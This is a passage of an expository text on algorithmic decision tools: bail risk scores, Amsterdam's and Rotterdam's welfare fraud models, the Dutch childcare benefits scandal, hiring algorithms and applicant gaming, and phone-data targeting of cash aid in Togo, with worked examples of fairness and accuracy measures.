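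Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to examine whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Random assignment makes this comparison possible despite the missing outcomes. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 defendants in each group would be re-arrested if released. The judge releases 150 of them without the score and 130 with it, so the court sees 150 and 130 re-arrests. The score must therefore have led the judge to require bail from 20 more people who would have been re-arrested. The calculation works without knowing the figure of 250, as long as it is about the same in both groups. The same subtraction works for people who would not be re-arrested.

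They found no significant improvement. Following the PSA's recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have required bail from more people who posed no problem. The judge was the better choice if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.8 times as bad as a release that ends in re-arrest. The evidence was unclear for lower ratios. Recommendations from Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, were also too harsh, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

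The Dane County result is consistent with the New York one. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model and the judges at the same detention rate, while Dane County's rules recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it. A stricter cut-off produces more false positives however good the ranking is. The New York model was also trained on a very large number of local cases, whereas the PSA is a national formula with nine inputs.

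Other judges might react differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County records to simulate judges with different biases and found that those biases can change the effect such an experiment measures.

A second trial supports this. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges make the initial decision from paperwork without a hearing. Judges who received the PSA released 24% of defendants without bail, compared with 18% for judges who did not. Utah's judges were harsher than the recommendations, so the score made them more lenient. The paper's figures imply that about 17% of defendants in the group with the score were re-arrested within two years, compared with 16% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

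Whether Utah's decisions improved depends on which outcome one measures and how heavily one weighs unnecessary bail. Imai and colleagues sort defendants by what would happen under each decision. Some would not be re-arrested either way, some would be re-arrested either way, some would be re-arrested only if released without bail, and some only if the judge imposed it. A risk score gives the same rating to a person whom bail would deter and one whom it wouldn't. When the researchers weighted unnecessary bail heavily, decisions made with the PSA were usually better than those made without it. With other weights, the comparison was unclear or varied with the outcome measured.

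Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. It cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%, a much larger change than any of the trials produced by giving judges a score. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and re-arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

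## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Smart Check was a model meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Amsterdam tested it for unequal error rates before relying on it.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the project to 2019. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant urgently needs, and investigators find nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that its model, Smart Check, would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

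### What the model predicted

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". That label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud, so "fraud model" is a slightly misleading name. Lighthouse Reports, which audited the model, writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

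An application is already right or wrong when it arrives, so Smart Check's predictions didn't depend on future chance events, unlike predictions of dropout or re-arrest. The difficulty came from its training records, which reflected whom staff had chosen to investigate (the selective labels problem again) and what they had counted as an error.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that can reveal ethnicity, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a method that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each input raised or lowered a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer then checked whether the flag made sense, a second officer investigated,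 and a third employee decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded by cutting the number of inputs and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

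### Choosing what to equalize

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with reporters, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that officials ran on the real data. The results for the first model show how much a judgment of fairness depends on the measure used.

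| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, but the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that, in the data, 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. Because these base rates differ, the impossibility results described earlier rule out equalizing all four measures.

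The city chose to equalize the third measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This measure is also practical, since it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. But it doesn't equalize the risk to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. If both groups had a false positive share of 15%, at these base rates the model would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

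By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were biased too, but against Dutch nationals and women.

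### Repairing the training data

The city's data scientists tried to close the gap by reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 500 investigations of people with a Western nationality and 500 of people with a non-Western nationality, and that investigators found a problem in 200 of the first group and 300 of the second. A model trained on these records will associate any input that is more common in the second group with a higher chance of a problem, even if it has no data on nationality.

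The developers can correct this by giving the records different weights. They count each of the 200 Western records with a problem as 1.25 records and each of the 300 without one as 0.83, so the Western group has the equivalent of 250 records of each kind. They do the reverse for the non-Western group, counting the 300 records with a problem as 0.83 each and the 200 without one as 1.25. During training, errors on records with higher weights are penalized more heavily. Nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, so an input that helped only by hinting at nationality stops being useful. The numbers here are invented, but Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions.

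Reweighting removes an error if the original difference arose because investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants. But if those applications did contain more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are hard to fill in for someone who reads little Dutch, reweighting removes accurate information. The records alone don't show which explanation is true.

On the old applications, the repair gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the repair also substantially widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong, as well as the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city's own bias analysis had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness to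 migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had started. The bias had also changed direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

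There were probably too many investigations because the threshold was much too low, which Lighthouse Reports considers an easy problem to fix. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of the new applications were worth investigating, and that nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among new applicants, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.1, which is a risk of only 9%.

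The reversed bias is harder to explain. A group's false positive share depends on three things:

false positive share = Σ P(*x* | group) × *F*(*x*) × P(nothing wrong | *x*, group).

Here *x* is the data on an application, *F*(*x*) is 1 if the model flags an application with that data and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum is over every possible *x*. Reweighting changes only *F*. The other two terms describe the applicants and can change after the developers have finished the model.

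Suppose a model flags everyone with an incomplete housing record. In the old data, 20% of Western applicants have an incomplete record, and half of those have done nothing wrong. Among non-Western applicants, 25% have an incomplete record, and 40% of those have done nothing wrong. The model therefore wrongly flags 10% of each group. A year later, 24% of Western applicants and 20% of non-Western applicants have an incomplete record. If the same fractions of those have done nothing wrong, the model now wrongly flags 12% of Western applicants and 8% of non-Western applicants. It is 50% more likely to wrongly flag a Western applicant, although nobody has changed the model. This kind of change in the data is called distribution shift, and it can undo a fairness repair even if the model stays about as accurate as before.

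The apparent bias could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The investigators could also have caused the apparent bias, because a flag counts as wrong only if they find nothing. If they were stricter with foreign applicants, fewer of those applicants' flags would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against the Dutch.

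### Whether to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but repeatedly postponed it. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at another benefits agency, the national UWV, whose fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch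 surnames more often and more harshly.

Bias alone was a weak reason to prefer the caseworkers, because they had erred against the same groups as the model did in the pilot. The city needed to compare the size of their errors on the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the pilot didn't allow this because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening. The lack of any clear benefit was a better reason to stop, but the city hadn't tried a higher threshold. It could have tested one without risk to applicants by calculating scores and not acting on them, as hospitals can with a sepsis alert.

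Others oppose such models however well they perform. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Amnesty argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, and that technical fixes can't remove biases that come from society. Amsterdam's experience supports the doubts about fixes, but one short pilot with a badly set threshold can't show that every fix would fail.

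### Rotterdam's earlier model

Amsterdam's model looks careful compared with the one Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how reporters spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

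The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average.

The reporters tested the effect of each input by making two copies of the data that differed only in that input. When everyone was listed as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone was listed as speaking good Dutch. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men with otherwise identical records. A migrant mother, a profile that combined several traits, was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

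These tests show which factors affected the scores but not whether the scores were wrong, because the reporters didn't have the results of the investigations, which Amsterdam's tests included. Still, other evidence suggests that Rotterdam's scores were poor. Age had the most influence on the scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

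Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found some violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" refers to this rate, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations with the model and 210 without it. The model would therefore have spared about 105 people a needless investigation, but it concentrated suspicion on young people, mothers and migrants. Its code contained a test for such imbalances, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after other internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove.

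### Disputing a score

Fairness tests compare groups, but a person whom a model has wrongly flagged needs a way to dispute their own result. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that an institution revoke a decision. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, and from justification, which is the case for using the model at all.

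The data, the reason and the review described earlier help only if the reviewer can change the outcome. Smart Check did fairly well on paper, with 15 documented inputs, a readable model and several employees between the score and the decision. But the investigation was itself one of the harms, and an applicant who can appeal a refused benefit still cannot undo a home visit.

### The childcare benefits scandal

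Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had none of these three things. Over six years, the tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Accounts differ on how much an algorithm contributed to the scandal. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm "a leading role", while the newsroom's explainer on Rotterdam says the extent of its role is unclear. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which is mainly about the algorithm, calls it a small but important part of the scandal.

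From 2013, the tax authorities used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores. According to a post in the AI Incident Database, the model was a first filter, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. The model therefore had a discriminatory influence on whom officials investigated, though it did not determine what happened to those people afterward.

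That was up to the law and the officials who applied it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" rule. If a family received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share of the childcare costs, officials could demand the full €10,000 back, while a proportionate rule would reclaim only a small part. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents, knowing that some had obeyed the law, and refused payment plans to those they accused of malice or gross negligence. The law had no hardship clause, and the courts upheld the harsh approach until October 2019.

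If the tax authorities had picked parents at random, fewer of the victims would have been foreign, but a missing signature could still have ruined any family they picked. If repayments had been proportionate, the model would still have discriminated but done far less damage. It remains unclear how many of the accused parents the model selected. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, and in February 2021 an MP told DutchNews.nl (2021) that "we haven't really looked under the bonnet".

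Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Officials couldn't have explained the scores, because the system didn't show them which facts had produced a score. But even a parent who knew exactly which signature was missing would have owed the money, because the officials and judges who could have reduced the debt applied the same rule.

The agency that now pays these benefits uses another algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. A wrong flag does much less harm when it leads to an offer of help. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the national audit office found serious flaws in 2025, including that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency still hasn't listed the algorithm in the public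 register, so parents can't check how it works.

### What "you would have passed if" can reveal

A common way to give people a reason for a decision is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". Software searches for a small change to the person's data that would reverse the decision. This takes little computation, works with any model and gives an explanation that is easy to understand.

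Huang and Grote find that such explanations help people adapt more than they help them object. Many of these explanations are usually true at once. For example, a rejected job applicant might have succeeded with another year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that picks the explanation has a strong incentive to offer the first, which shows him how to improve his chances, rather than the second, which gives him grounds for a complaint.

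Giving people every relevant explanation quickly becomes impractical. A model might accept a black woman if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. Covering every combination of changes to three such traits takes seven explanations, and ten traits take 1,023, even if each trait has only one alternative value. Showing people their data is also an easier way to find simple mistakes. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, the applicant can see the error in the file but not in an explanation about income.

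Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private data about others. Case workers also cost money, and people who learn how a model works can adjust their data to suit it. Huang and Grote note that this is easier for those who are already well off.

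Counterfactual explanations are least useful for detecting a badly chosen prediction target. They change the person's data but leave the model as it is, so they assume that it predicts the right thing. A patient whom the care-management software passed over might learn that she would have qualified if her medical bills had been $3,000 higher. This suggests that the score follows spending, but not that spending understates the needs of people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to establish that. In Amsterdam, an explanation such as "You would have passed with one address fewer" would not give even a clue to the target, because it reads the same whether the model predicts fraud, honest mistakes or an investigator's prejudices.

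It would be more useful to tell people whether they would have passed if the model had predicted something else. That requires training a second model on a different target, which an individual applicant can't do. Huang and Grote therefore treat the choice of target as something the institution must justify to everyone, rather than something for each person to contest. They acknowledge that other scholars define contestability more broadly, to include challenges to the system as a whole. The Participation Council made such a challenge in Amsterdam. It got the city to remove some inputs but had no power to stop the project, and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

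## Hiring algorithms and applicants who adapt to them

Hiring models are unusually easy to influence because job applicants can rewrite a résumé in minutes, whereas a welfare applicant can't easily change how many addresses a city has on record for them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany used software to filter or rank candidates, and research in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

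### What hiring models predict

HireVue sells assessments based on recorded interviews and online games. Wang and colleagues report that its models predict a different target for each job, such as the number of sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and average client ratings for tutors. Each target stands in for job performance, as cost did for health need. A flight attendant who leaves after ten months for a better job counts as a failure, and students' ratings of their teachers are known to be biased.

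Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021) report AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 across industries in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a white paper by the company's staff. They write that an AUC above 0.60 suggests a model can distinguish two groups "fairly well", but Wang and colleagues found no evidence for that standard. The first Epic sepsis model, with an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan, would have met it. HireVue trains its models on people its customers have already hired, so the AUCs may not hold for the much wider range of people who apply.

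Conventional résumé screeners learn from an employer's past applicants. A general-purpose language model can instead compare a résumé with a job advertisement without any training on the employer's records. The employer then does not have to choose an outcome to predict, but this also means nobody has checked whether the ratings predict anything. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomized experiment in which leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications.

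### How a signal stops working

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law named after him. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target. When English hospitals later had a target for emergency department waiting times, they reported seeing 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had waited less than four hours. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances.

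The same thing can happen to a hiring model. Suppose 100 people apply for a programming job and half of them are capable. In the employer's past records, 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the others used certain technical terms in their résumés, because people who have done the work tend to describe it that way. A model trained on these records picks everyone who uses the terms. It picks 40 capable applicants and 10 others, so 80% of its picks are capable.

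Then a careers website publishes the terms, and half of the applicants who lacked them (5 capable applicants and 20 others) add them. The model now picks 45 capable applicants and 30 others, so only 60% of its picks are capable. If the employer has time for only 50 interviews, a third of the people who used the terms all along will not get one. Once everyone adds the terms, the share of picks who are capable falls to 50%, which is no better than choosing at random.

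The model would still do well when tested on the old records. But employers' use of the model has changed the relationship between an applicant's résumé and their ability, which is a form of distribution shift.

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The designer looks for a rule that still works after applicants respond to it by changing their data, which they do if the benefit to them outweighs the effort and expense. Suppose an employer wants people whose true test score is at least 70, and coaching can add up to 10 points without teaching anything useful. A cut-off of 70 lets in coached applicants with true scores as low as 60. A cut-off of 80 keeps them out, but applicants with true scores in the 70s must pay for coaching to pass, and those who can't afford it fail.

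Designers sometimes foresee such incentives. For example, Life Years from Transplant, the rejected American kidney score described earlier, would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, so patients could have benefited from neglecting their kidneys without falsifying anything. Few would probably have done so, but this was never tested because the score never came into use. The designers of a public allocation system still have good reason to avoid such an incentive.

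### When stricter selection backfires

A measure can also fail when nobody is trying to manipulate it, because the people with the highest scores are partly the most skilled and partly the luckiest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, express this as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They study how closely *M* and *G* are related among the top scorers as selection becomes stricter. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

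If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and are independent, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and stricter selection still finds better people on average. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the correlation becomes negative, and stricter selection finds worse people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

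Suppose 1,000 applicants have skill levels spread evenly from 0 to 10. Hiring software scores 990 of them to within one point of their true skill. It misreads the files of the other ten, at random, and scores them 20 points too high. An employer that hires the top 20 scorers gets these ten, whose skill averages about 5, and ten others whose skill is close to 10. An employer that hires the top ten gets only the misread applicants.

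El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, that when a measure's errors have thick tails, even a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, the formulas had an average correlation of only 0.44 with job performance. But the errors in hiring scores may not have such thick tails, and capping a score at 100 limits how much it can overrate an applicant. Gaming makes extreme errors more likely, because a few applicants may game the score heavily while most don't game it at all.

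### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best evidence on machine-written applications comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares about 61,000 coding jobs posted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it was tailored to the job.

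Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring. Freelancers who spent more time on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones, and among those hired, one standard deviation more tailoring was associated with a roughly 5 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. This fits the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative because only able people find it worth the effort.

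By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of the same improvement had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted five-star ratings. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken freelancers less time.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any signalling, so that employers could judge freelancers only by price and by facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The actual signal had not disappeared completely by 2024, when employers still gave tailoring some weight.

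Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened when the platform introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare freelancers with and without access. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on web programming and marketing jobs over eight months. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and gaining access to it helped weaker writers most. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

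Employers turned to freelancers' reputation scores, which summarize past work on the platform. The correlation between these scores and getting a reply rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favours established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay. If employers had started choosing much less able people, completion would probably have fallen, so the harm may be smaller than the simulation suggests. But the data end only five months after the tool's launch.

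The employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to tailored letters within a month. A screening model trained on applications from 2022 would have kept scoring those letters highly until someone retrained it.

Screening models might also favour machine-written text. Galdin and Silbert's grader, a language model, gave proposals from the platform's AI tool an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. An employer who used such a model to screen for tailoring would have ranked the machine-written proposals far ahead. This doesn't show that the grader preferred a machine's style, because those proposals may have addressed the job more closely. In a small check, the grader's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. A cleaner test would give a screener human-written and machine-written résumés containing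 the same facts.

Older software was easier to fool. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, that gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. HireVue's chief scientist says that generative AI has made résumés even less reliable (HireVue, 2025), but the company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells other ways to assess applicants.

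### Adaptation that makes people better

Some ways people raise their scores also make them better at the job. In the earlier example, suppose the 25 applicants had learned the technical terms by taking a programming course, and the course had made 15 of the 20 weaker ones capable. The model would then pick 60 capable applicants and 15 others. Its precision would still be 80%, and the employer would have 15 more capable people to choose from.

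An employer can therefore ask whether the easiest way to raise a score also improves the applicant's work. Practising for a test of real programming tasks probably does, while copying a list of terms doesn't. Writing help can also reveal ability rather than hide it. Cui and colleagues cite research on another online labour market where writing assistance that did not use generative AI helped people get hired and left employers no less satisfied. Employers there may have been rejecting good workers because of poor writing.

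### Hiring tools compared with recruiters

Even a measure that applicants can influence may be better than a recruiter's judgment. Li and colleagues analysed 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only 10% of the people they interviewed were hired.

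The researchers trained a model on the applications from the first two years to predict who would be hired if interviewed, and updated it as new outcomes came in. They estimated that 32% of the applicants it picked from later applications would have been hired. But the model would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%.

A second model also gave weight to exploration, by favouring applicants whose chances were uncertain. It ranked people by the highest plausible estimate of their chances. For example, an applicant with a 15% chance, give or take 12 points, would rank above one with a 20% chance, give or take 3, because their highest plausible estimates are 27% and 23%. Interviewing such people also provides data about groups the company has rarely hired. An estimated 27% of this model's picks would have been hired, and 24.3% of them were Black or Hispanic.

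These estimates come from past records rather than a field experiment, and the outcomes are known only for applicants whom recruiters interviewed. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those picked by stricter recruiters did no better in interviews than those picked by more lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters weren't seeing signs of talent that were absent from the data. The study is weaker in its choice of target, because a model that predicts hiring learns what the company's interviewers like. Data on later job performance were encouraging but covered few people. Applicants wrote these résumés for human screeners, so the study doesn't test how the models would do after applicants adapted to them.

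*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment in which an algorithm randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about software engineers. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that algorithms may improve hiring, though the algorithm again predicted whether candidates would pass the company's interviews.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment on interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whom to hire.

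| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group received about one more offer per 100 applicants, an increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

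The experiment is strong evidence that an AI can gather useful information, but it didn't test whether an AI can predict who will do well, because people made all the decisions. The recruiters gave the AI interviews less weight and the language test more, which may have helped. A voice interview is also harder to prepare with a chatbot than a cover letter, though it's probably possible. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.

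In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly by advertising three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024, which drew 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' of whether applicants had found jobs a year later and how senior those jobs were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they scored the rest. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores.

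This is the best evidence here that a hiring model can outperform recruiters, and it comes from a time when applicants could already use chatbots to prepare. But finding a job doesn't show that an applicant will do it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so its scores may partly predict which applicants will pass its screening at other companies.

Applicants can also respond to an automated interview by dropping out. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to record their answers alone, have a live online interview or have no interview. Compared with no interview, recorded interviews reduced the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, and live interviews by 17. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete them. A follow-up experiment suggested that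 people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition. An employer that uses AI to score recorded interviews may therefore rank its candidates more accurately but have fewer strong ones to choose from.

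## Phone data and the targeting of cash aid in Togo

In 2020, pandemic lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working, and the government had almost no information to use in deciding whom to help. More than half of the West African country's population of about 8 million lived below the international poverty line. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, hadn't asked about wealth.

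In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash programme named after the Ewé word for solidarity. People could apply and be paid on any mobile phone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* reports that the government built the system in a few weeks. The first phase paid about 510,000 informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, in and around the capital. The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor, but they could afford to pay only 29% of the people who registered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped choose the recipients.

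### From phone records to payments

1. Choose the areas. An existing model had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the programme covered the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.
2. Survey a sample. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who appeared to live in those cantons and obtained 8,915 usable responses. Measuring consumption takes a long interview about hundreds of purchases, so they asked about possessions and family members instead. A formula turned 12 such facts into an estimate of daily consumption. Economists call this a proxy means test.
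3. Learn the link. Boosted decision trees learned to predict that estimate from roughly 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as where they made calls, how often they called at night and how much mobile data they used.
4. Score all subscribers. The model estimated the daily consumption of everyone who had recently used either of Togo's two phone networks.
5. Pay the poorest. People who registered from the chosen cantons received money if their estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day.

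For five months, women received about $15.50 a month and men $13. The programme later expanded to more cantons and paid 138,589 people in all, according to *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023).

The target, a proxy means test score, was an estimate of consumption, which is itself a stand-in for need. The proxy means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there. The phone scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test.

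### How many poor people the model missed

Exclusion error is the share of intended recipients who don't receive a benefit, or 1 minus recall. Suppose a programme can pay 290 of 1,000 phone subscribers and is meant for the 290 poorest. The phone model's exclusion error was 53%, so a programme using it would pay about 136 of them and miss about 154. It would also pay about 154 people who are less poor, because it fills all 290 places.

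The 2022 study compared the exclusion errors of several methods in the rural programme and in a simulated nationwide one.

| Method | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
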